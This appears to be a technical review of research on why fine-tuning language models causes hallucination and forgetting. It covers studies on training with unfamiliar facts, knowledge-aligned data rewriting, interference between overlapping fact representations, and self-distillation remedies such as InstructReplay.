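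The best training examples were facts the model could only sometimes recall. Training only on these "maybe-known" facts gave a peak accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts, mainly because the model got better at recalling other maybe-known facts. Practice at retrieving such facts apparently helps, which fits the evidence that recall is partly a skill.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8% at the peak, and accuracy no longer fell with further training. But the model now answered only 58.7% of the questions, and it left out some facts it could have given. It answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43% when it answered everything.

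The experiment used one model and short questions, with no other tasks mixed in. Kaplan and colleagues have since reproduced the main result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

### What a model learns from unfamiliar examples

If guessing is a learned behaviour, changing the answers attached to unfamiliar questions should change what the model does when it does not know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model finds it hard to learn each unfamiliar answer separately, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best it can do without looking at the question is a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers P that gives the lowest total error over the unfamiliar examples:

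P_unf = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the training answer to the i-th unfamiliar question, and L is the training error. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is the mix of training answers to the unfamiliar questions.

One experiment compared two models trained on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first model's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, so the second model's guesses followed the pattern of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training set.

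Kang and colleagues trained three models on trivia questions. The first, trained only on true answers, made more errors as the questions became less familiar. The second, whose unfamiliar examples all had the answer "I don't know", increasingly gave that reply instead. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and its replies did not vary with familiarity. So for a model to learn when to abstain, the refusals in its training data need to be on questions it cannot answer. Reinforcement learning also taught the model either to guess or to abstain, depending on how the reward treated "I don't know".

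These results strongly support the hypothesis as Schulman stated it. The models had the same starting weights and training method, and they behaved differently on unfamiliar questions because their unfamiliar training examples had different answers.

### Training answers that contradict the model

A model that does not know the correct answer to a question often favors a wrong one. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, studied what happens when tuning data contradict that wrong answer. They took multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and recorded which option each base model preferred. For each model they built three training sets of equal size. The "harmonious" set had questions the model already answered correctly. The "incompatible" set had questions it got wrong, paired with the correct answers. The "self-aligning" set paired those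 same questions with the model's own wrong answers.

Models trained on their own errors did better than models trained on the correct answers. Averaged over three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, they scored 5.3 points higher on held-out questions from the same source, 9.8 points on MMLU questions in the same field and 7.0 points on MMLU questions in other fields. Both groups trained on the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the gap. Models trained on the harmonious set did best. With the three smaller models, Ren and colleagues also added the necessary facts to each incompatible training question, so that the model could read the answer rather than learn it. This raised average accuracy from 35.6% to 42.8%.

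The design may exaggerate the harm from training on correct answers, because in the incompatible set the right answer is never the option the model prefers. A model could therefore reduce its training error by learning to avoid its first choice, which would hurt it on every later question it could have answered. After incompatible training in history, Mistral 7B scored 29% on MMLU history questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 50% after training on its own errors. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the model learned a bad way of choosing answers and may still have known the facts.

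Complete agreement with the model was not ideal either. Ren and colleagues combined the incompatible and self-aligning sets in different proportions, and a mixture usually beat either set alone. They suggest that training the model only on its own answers made its predictions too sharp, and that tuning works best when the model's answers stay close to those it gave before.

### Removing what the model cannot recall

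Instruction data mostly consist of longer responses, which can mix known and unknown facts in one sentence. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning tries to limit these responses to facts the base model has already learned. Meta did something like this for Llama 3, according to Gekhman and colleagues. *PRISM* (2026) addresses the same problem by changing the training objective rather than the data, to limit how much training raises the model's confidence on tokens that carry facts.

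Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of aligning the data. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open base model, on the opening exchanges of 3,468 English conversations written by volunteers. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to prepare the training data:

1. GPT-5 mini splits each response into single claims, about 18.5 on average, and marks those that require knowledge. Opinions, and claims that follow from the prompt, do not.
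2. For each claim that requires knowledge, it writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each of them twice.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions receive an answer that implies it and no more than two receive an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the whole response with a refusal.

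About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. Recall Rewrite removed the other 8,199 and turned 302 responses into refusals. Many of the removed claims were true. For example, one response stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten of its answers, so the method deleted the 85% figure and left the rest of the response unchanged.

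Becker and colleagues compared this with three other methods. FLAME (2024) replaces the human responses with the base model's own. UNIT (2025) deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues also designed, starts from the base model's responses and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. They then asked each tuned model for short biographies of 500 people and had another model check every claim against Wikipedia.

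| Training data | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported share of claims | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The factuality score in the last column, FActScore, more than doubles with Recall Rewrite, but it is a poor guide to the size of the improvement because it counts refusals as 100% supported. The score is the average supported share over all 500 biographies, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The 252 refusals contribute about 50 of Recall Rewrite's 76 points. Without refusals, the average score is about 52 with Recall Rewrite and 34 with the original data.

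Even that comparison overstates the improvement from Recall Rewrite, because the model refused to write about the people it knew least about. On the 248 people both models wrote about, the model trained on the original data averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 49% of its claims were supported. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56%. So of the 20-point rise in the supported share, about 12 points came from declining the harder requests and about 8 from writing more accurate biographies.

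Declining those requests was mostly sensible. The model trained on the original data wrote about 248 people whom the other model declined to write about, and for 224 of them, less than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Across all 500 requests, Recall Rewrite halved the number of true claims but also cut false ones from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the user.

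UNIT provides evidence that does not depend on refusals. It deleted uncertain claims from the training data, and the resulting model made about a third fewer false claims and nearly the same number of true ones. The original responses had apparently taught the model to add details that it had no basis for.

The differences were smaller on a second benchmark, WildHalu, which covers 500 real-world entities of many kinds. There, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals. In OLMo 3 7B, it also raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%.

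### Were the refusals or the known facts responsible?

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds examples of refusing. The refusal examples matter a good deal. When Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but included only 100 refusal examples, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's.

One test varied only the share of known claims in the training data. Every training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. In the first set, all the knowledge-dependent claims in the ordinary responses were known, meaning that the base model could recall them. In the second, half were known, and in the third, none were. The share of claims in biographies that were supported was 51.8% with only known claims, 39.5% with the even mix and 39.1% with only unknown claims.

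The number of refusals differed much more, at 214, 13 and 4. All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but these had a large effect only when the ordinary responses stayed within what the model knew. One would expect this from Kang and colleagues' results. If the data contain refusals for some unknown facts and confident answers for others, not knowing is no longer a useful signal of when to refuse.

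The results also differ from the linear trend that Gekhman and colleagues found, because going from half unknown claims to all unknown made almost no difference. Perhaps a moderate number of unknown claims is enough to teach a model to guess in long responses. The test covers only one model and one data set. The average response also became shorter as the share of known claims fell (16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims), so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of unknown claims.

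The refusals also lowered the model's instruction-following score. Some of the 302 were mistakes by the rewriting model, which had refused requests such as one for a funny joke. The trained model then refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of whether models obey checkable instructions, and most of these asked for creative writing. It scored 54.3%, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on the original responses. On the prompts it did not refuse, the two models scored almost the same. Training on a few bad examples had made the model refuse more prompts, and the benchmark counted those refusals as failures to follow instructions.

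Schulman had expected reinforcement learning to teach models when to hold back, and the published versions of OLMo 3 7B are roughly consistent with that. Becker and colleagues found that the model refused to write 9 biographies after supervised fine-tuning alone, 200 after further training on preferences, and 229 after the final stage, reinforcement learning. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%, and the number of supported claims did not fall below its starting level. Most of the change came from training on preferences, which, like reinforcement learning, compares good answers with bad ones. Each stage used different data, so we cannot tell from these figures which part of the training was responsible.

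### Does the habit depend on shared weights?

The behavioural hypothesis does not require facts and instructions to compete for weights, and a model that stored facts separately could learn to guess in the same way. In experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues, changing what the training answers contained changed how much the models guessed. The best explanation for guessing about unfamiliar things is therefore a mismatch between the training data and what the model knows, so this kind of overconfidence is not evidence of interference.

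The hypothesis is less able to explain why accuracy also fell on facts the model had known well, as Gekhman and colleagues found. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at its peak but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. It answered every question throughout, so a greater willingness to answer cannot explain the drop. A model that guessed only when it did not know the answer would still have got these questions right. To explain the drop, training would have to teach the model to stop using facts it still has.

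Training on answers a model does not know may teach it to guess. *PRISM* cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts suppressed the cues that a subject's name normally provides, so the model gave a generic but plausible answer even when it had encoded the right one. But these errors could also occur because learning new facts disturbed the old ones in the weights they share. An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying how much the new facts resemble the old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Varying the share of unknown facts cannot separate them, because both explanations predict more errors as the model learns more of those facts.

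## Why does learning one fact disturb another?

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model both how to answer a question and what the answer is, and Kaplan and colleagues set out to separate the two. Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered four relations, such as which country a place is in. They sorted the facts much as Gekhman and colleagues had, and kept only those the model always recalled (known) or never recalled (unknown). The mixed training set had 8,000 facts of each kind, and the control had only known facts. They held back other known facts for testing. Because the model doesn't train on these, its accuracy on them shows how training affects old knowledge.

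### The loss comes with the new facts

Most of the tests used a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. In the first epoch or two on the mixed set, it learned the question-and-answer format, got nearly all the known training questions right, and reached 93% on the held-out facts. Then it began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. Accuracy levelled off once the model had learned them.

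The control model, trained only on known facts, had no such decline and ended at 95.8% accuracy on the held-out ones. It had learned the same format, so learning the format did not by itself cause the decline. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly, with held-out accuracy of 85–86% after mixed training and 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

Accuracy fell more on less firmly held facts. On facts that the 1.5-billion-weight model recalled with only some prompts, mixed training cut accuracy from about 64% to 43%, while the control, trained on known facts alone, stayed near 60%. But the control did worse on one group, the facts that were never the model's top answer before training but sometimes appeared when answers were sampled. Accuracy on these started at about 16% and fell to 4–5% in the control, compared with 14% after mixed training. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that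 practice on easy facts makes a model worse at retrieving faint ones. The effect on total accuracy is small because only about 5% of the facts were in this group, but it means that learning a format can still lower accuracy on some facts.

Practice also helps a model keep facts it already knows. In the mixed run, accuracy on the known facts in the training set ended at 99%, 21 points above accuracy on the held-out ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found a similar difference with biomedical codes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 400 pairs from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, in which "mitochondrion" has the code GO:0005739. Before training, the model knew 22 of these pairs and 21 of another 400 held-out pairs. Over 20 epochs, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. Known pairs in the training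 set first went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of the held-out ones (hazard ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32).

The direction of that result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because it rests on 43 facts and one training run. A pair also counted as lost after a single wrong answer, even if the model later got it right. The study had no control trained only on known pairs, so it can't show that the new codes caused the losses. It does add evidence that practice protects facts very different from the places and books Kaplan and colleagues used.

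### Keeping new facts out

If absorbing new facts causes the damage, keeping a model from absorbing them should prevent it. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the mixed training while freezing different parts of the Qwen model. The table gives the share of questions the model then answered correctly.

| Weights that training could change | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
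|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, values only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, keys only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers, all | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the choice of which weights to train matters only because it affects how many new facts the model learns. The relationship is not perfect. When they trained only one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer, held-out accuracy was as low as 90.1%, although the model learned fewer than 1% of the new facts. Models trained this way also learned the task less well, which may explain the lower accuracy.

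In the two larger models, training all the attention weights taught enough new facts to cause forgetting, and only restricting training to a single attention matrix prevented it. The table therefore doesn't prove that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers and are safe if those are frozen. Selective freezing needs adjusting for each model, and it is useful only to a developer who wants to teach a task or a style without teaching new facts.

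### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

A developer who does want the new facts can use self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy is the teacher and the model in training is the student. Training minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

where L_task is the ordinary error on the training answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is an average over the token positions in the training examples:

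L_distill = average of τ² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The temperature τ rescales the scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1. If the student moves to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01, but if it moves to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence therefore penalizes large shifts much more than small ones.

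Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy as the teacher, and then trained on the mixed set with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lost 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the original base model was the teacher instead, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worse on held-out facts, perhaps because the penalty pulled it back towards a model that had not learned the format.

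Methods that limit changes to the weights but not to the output worked much less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried penalising distance from an earlier set of weights, protecting the weights that seemed most important for known facts, and training a small LoRA add-on. At their best settings, these methods left held-out accuracy between 80% and 84%. Protecting the important weights more strongly raised it to 86.9%, but then the model learned only 44% of the new facts.

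They then tried both remedies on real instruction data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Another model selected the examples that contained facts and wrote test questions about them, which yielded 229 held-out facts that the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model knew firmly. Over five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A judge model also compared answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. It preferred the base model's answers in about 39% of cases, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. With only 200 instructions, the differences among the three tuned models are too small to rank them.

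The Alpaca experiment comes closest to testing whether instruction tuning harms knowledge, and it found little harm. Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 7.4 points from its peak, but the drop from the base model was 2.6 points, or six questions out of 229. After the third epoch, the score was higher than the base model's. The experiment also had no control run on instructions without new facts, so something other than the new facts might have caused the late decline.

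In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related penalty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, which contains general trivia questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions on Wikipedia text raised this to 51.6% without lowering the medical score. Ordinary training on the same text lowered TriviaQA accuracy to 32.9%, so the benefit came from matching the base model's probabilities, not from seeing more general text.

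Most of the loss in that study apparently came from how the tuned model phrased its answers rather than from lost knowledge. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that only the base model had answered correctly, and 77% of the tuned model's failures were due to format or wordiness, such as adding an unwanted explanation to a right answer. With four worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Their penalty may therefore have preserved concise answering as much as factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' main result is less open to this objection, because their control learned the same format without the loss.

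### Habit, capacity or overlap?

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for why new facts displace old ones. Under the behavioural hypothesis, the model learns a habit of guessing, which should do similar harm whatever the new facts are about. If the network lacks capacity, the harm should depend most on the number of new facts. If representations overlap, it should depend most on how similar the new facts are to the old ones.

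To tell these apart, they invented places, assigned each to a real country, and taught the Qwen model which country each place was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones ("Bergadena" comes from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers. Using invented names or random codes as the answers instead of real countries made little difference. The drop was still 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

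In a finer version of the test, Kaplan and colleagues used 10,000 facts per condition and replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random code. Before training, they measured how closely the model's representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

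| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for overlap, since the similarity existed before training and the order of the drops matches it exactly. Changes inside the network also support overlap. Training on either random identifiers or name-like places first shifted the representations of held-out places by about 5%, apparently because the model was learning the format. The shift stopped there with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like places. Self-distillation kept it near 5% even with name-like places.

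The test is evidence against a habit that affects every question equally, but it can't rule out a narrower one, such as guessing a country whenever a name looks like a place. If such a habit spread from Bergadena to Milan because the network represents them similarly, that would itself be a form of interference, so it would be hard to tell whether habit or interference explains the result.

Capacity does not explain these results, because the model had room for a million arbitrary facts with almost no loss in performance, but it can matter in other models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two very small models, of 6 million weights each, mainly on English text, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With a penalty on changes to its earlier predictions, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish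 without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models that predicted text equally well before fine-tuning, the larger ones forgot less. Some small commercial models have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so capacity may be a constraint for them.

Overlap can do damage in more than one way. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes forgetting as a change in the geometry of a network's features, the patterns that its internal activity encodes. A feature may end up with less room, or it may survive but no longer be read correctly by later layers, which would be an access failure.

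### How a memory with overlapping keys forgets

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with an associative memory, a simplified model of how a network might store facts. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer, such as Italy, has an output direction u. The memory stores a fact by multiplying the two together and adding the result to a single table of weights:

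W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

Here the sum runs over all stored subjects x, and f(x) is the right answer for x. To look up Milan, the memory multiplies W by Milan's key and gives each possible answer y a score:

s_y(Milan) = u_yᵀ W k_Milan = Σ (u_y · u_f(x)) × (k_x · k_Milan)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. The last factor, k_x · k_Milan, is the overlap between Milan's key and the key of another subject. If all keys were at right angles to each other, these overlaps would be zero, and only Milan's own fact would affect its scores. In practice keys overlap, so every stored fact adds a little to Milan's scores.

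Now suppose fine-tuning teaches the memory that Bergadena is in Greece. The usual training error raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the others in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them. One training step, with learning rate η, therefore changes the weights by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where ū is the average of all the output directions, weighted by those probabilities. The change has the same form as a stored fact, an answer multiplied by a key. Its effect on Milan's scores is

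Δs_y(Milan) = [η u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

The first bracket is the push that training gives to each answer, and it does not involve Milan. The second is the overlap between the two keys. How much the new fact disturbs the network's answer about Milan therefore depends on how similarly the network represents Milan and Bergadena.

For example, suppose the model scores Italy 0.5 above Greece as Milan's country, and learning the new fact raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by an amount equal to the overlap. If the overlap is 0.8, Greece overtakes Italy by 0.3, and the model places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, as it might be for a random identifier, Italy still leads by 0.4. The answer changes once the overlap exceeds Italy's initial lead of 0.5. A fact with a smaller initial lead would change at a smaller overlap, which fits the heavier losses among less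 firmly held facts.

With many new facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel, and what builds up is a random fluctuation. Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate chance of forgetting:

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d)))

Here m is the stored answer's initial lead, d is the number of entries in a key, and g is a decreasing function. S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all M new facts, or M times the average squared overlap. Forgetting should therefore increase with both the number of new facts and their overlap with old ones, as it did in the experiments.

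This account may also explain why penalties on the weights work poorly. They measure the size of ΔW, which is the same whether or not the new key overlaps with Milan's. Self-distillation instead penalises changes in the output scores, where the interference appears. Penalising changes to only the most likely tokens seems to be enough. A penalty on the teacher's top 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, protected old facts as well as the full version did, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did not protect them.

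Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, but it predicts the wrong order when given the similarities they measured. Ten thousand name-like places at a similarity of 0.71 give S a value of about 5,000, and a million identifiers at 0.45 give about 200,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. The formula also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but measurements inside the network show that they move. So the overlap that causes forgetting can't simply be the similarity in the table.

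### Shared and specific overlap

Palit and colleagues use a similar memory, but divide each key into a part common to all facts and a part specific to one:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

The direction μ is the same for every fact, e is different for each, and α measures how much the keys have in common. In a network with many dimensions, the e vectors of different facts are almost at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α. Learning a new fact therefore shifts the output for every old fact in the same way, in proportion to α. These shifts largely cancel if the new answers are spread evenly across the possible answers, which explains why recall in the biography experiments collapsed only when the new answers all came from one half of them.

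This may resolve the difficulty with the identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues spread the countries almost evenly over the new places, so pushes through the common part of the keys should have cancelled. Much of the 0.45 similarity between identifiers and cities could be harmless for this reason. But a name like Bergadena also resembles particular places such as Bergamo, and a few pushes towards random countries will rarely cancel. Neither group tested this combination of the two accounts.

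To check that the common push had caused the collapse in the biography experiments, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in output scores across the old facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact. In the simplified memory, each old fact drifted towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resembled its own, which is the process Kaplan and colleagues describe.

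Kaplan and colleagues' measurements suggest that the forgetting they observed was mainly the slow, specific kind. The representations of held-out places changed position relative to one another rather than only moving together, and this change was about three times as large under ordinary fine-tuning as under self-distillation. However, the researchers did not try to recover the lost answers, and they acknowledge that the model may still store some of the facts it failed to recall.

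Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose that new facts disrupt recall by drawing attention away from the name in the question. They taught a Qwen model facts about 2,000 invented people, such as where each had studied. They then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, and for one attribute used only people the model had never seen. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model already knew who were not in the fine-tuning set. As the share of unknown people grew, both attention to the person's name and accuracy fell.

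Two interventions support this explanation. The first, a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its earlier state, reduced the damage, though it might have done so by limiting change in general. In the second, Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts but used known facts for the last fifth of the training data. Its accuracy approached that of a model trained entirely on known facts, while the same data in shuffled order worked less well. Ending with known facts also helped with attributes that those facts did not cover, so the model had probably kept many of the facts it seemed to have lost.

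In these experiments, the damage spread through similar wording. After training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks that used similar words to ask something different, but by only 6.7 points on tasks that asked the same thing in different words. Shared wording can't be enough by itself, because Kaplan and colleagues asked the same question about every place and the random identifiers still did little harm. The results are compatible if a key represents both the name and the words around it. Palit and colleagues describe keys similarly, as the name together with the attribute being asked about.

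### How much of the behavioural hypothesis survives

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before training. Their results therefore concern the loss of old facts, and provide little evidence about whether a model guesses when it never knew the answer. Interference is the better explanation for the loss of old facts, and it also fits the losses that Gekhman and colleagues found on facts their model had known well.

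The behavioural hypothesis still largely holds for questions the model could never answer. Becker and colleagues tested their tuned models on questions about concepts that do not exist, so there was no old fact to disturb. In one set, built around invented words, the model trained on the original responses declined 44% of the unanswerable questions, while the model trained on responses limited to what it knew declined 66%. In another set, the figures were 51% and 79%. The second model also refused more questions that did have answers, and its training data included examples of refusing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unknown facts. But it does show that the content of the training answers changed how the model behaved when forgetting could not have been the cause.

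The two processes can also occur together. Training on long responses full of unfamiliar facts could teach a model to guess about obscure people. If training continued long enough for the model to learn those facts, it could also make the model less reliable at recalling facts about similar people it already knew. Limiting the data to known facts should prevent both problems. Self-distillation clearly reduces the forgetting, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it reduces guessing, and a teacher model that already guesses would train the student to guess too.

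The interference result may not extend to larger models or longer answers. Kaplan and colleagues used models of at most 8 billion weights and questions with answers of a few words. Dang and colleagues checked their main findings on a model of 32 billion weights, which is still small by current standards. More importantly, the interference in these experiments is between facts and other facts. Instruction tuning can cause it when the responses contain facts the model doesn't know, but teaching the same facts without instructions should cause similar losses.

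## Does adding or editing facts damage instruction-following?

Developers often fine-tune a model that already follows instructions on facts from a specialist field. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how this affects the model's other abilities, using three small instruction-tuned models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. They built two training sets of 9,600 question-and-answer pairs each, one on energy and engineering and the other based on biomedical articles published after the models were released. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each set for one pass.

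The models learned some of the facts. Their accuracy on 512 reworded questions per subject rose by about 15 percentage points on average. But they did much worse on most of the other tests Shi and colleagues ran. The table gives averages over the six fine-tuned models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in accuracy | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | −44.9 points | 190 | 20 |
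| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning puzzles | −36.0 points | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing code | −30.5 points | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | −28.0 points | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | −0.4 points | – | – |

The first four benchmarks require the model to write an answer. For MMLU, the researchers only compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. So the models apparently kept most of their general knowledge but stopped writing the kind of answer the other tests required.

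In one IFEval prompt, the model must write a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter with no capital letters. After fine-tuning on the biomedical questions, it replied "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This reply isn't a letter, and its capital P breaks the lowercase rule, which is the only rule the benchmark checks for this prompt.

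### A lost ability or a new habit?

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The simplest explanation is that the models learned from the training answers to keep all their responses short. Shi and colleagues also compared 60 models they had fine-tuned in ten different ways. The more a method shortened a model's responses, the more the model's accuracy tended to fall (the rank correlation on IFEval was 0.77).

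Brevity alone does not explain the failures, though. The pass rate fell by only 11 points on instructions about length, but it fell from 90% to 13% on instructions to start or end with a particular phrase, which are easy to follow in a short answer. In BIG-Bench Hard, the grading program could not find an answer in 45% of responses, up from 6%. When it did find one, accuracy still fell from 76% to 64%. The models may have skipped the written reasoning that these puzzles need, which would lower accuracy even if the models could still reason.

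Changing the wording of the training answers gives better evidence for a habit. In one of the ten methods, each original model first rewrote the answers in its own words and was then trained on the rewritten versions. The rewritten answers taught nearly the same facts, and the models gained 12.7 points on the new questions, compared with 15.2 with the original answers. But the average decline over the five benchmarks was 11.5 points instead of 28.1, so more than half of the damage seems to have come from the wording of the answers.

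It is less clear whether the new facts did any of the damage. The biomedical answers were shorter than the engineering ones (about 22 tokens against 37), and training on them did much more harm to two of the three models. But the models also learned more from them, so either the brevity or the new facts could be responsible. The missing control is a model trained on equally short answers to questions it could already answer. If that model did just as badly on IFEval, the new facts would not be responsible.

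This is interference in a broad sense, because training on one thing made the models worse at another. But facts and instruction-following were probably not competing for the same weights. Even a model with a separate store for facts would learn to be terse if all its training answers were terse.

### Replaying the model's own answers

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, InstructReplay, works by reminding the model how it used to respond. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, split equally between instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Fine-tuning then minimises

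L = L_facts + 0.25 × L_replay

where L_facts is the ordinary error on the new answers. L_replay is a self-distillation penalty with the original model as the teacher. Kaplan and colleagues applied theirs to the training examples themselves, whereas InstructReplay applies it to the saved answers.

This penalty reduced the average decline from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as before. SmolLM3 again wrote a full letter in lowercase. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time to find out which part mattered.

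| What the model rehearsed | IFEval change | Average decline, five benchmarks | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new factual answers (penalty) | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Its own free text, written without a prompt (penalty) | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Other writers' answers to the instructions (ordinary training) | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Its own answers to the instructions (ordinary training) | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
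| Its own answers to the instructions (penalty) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

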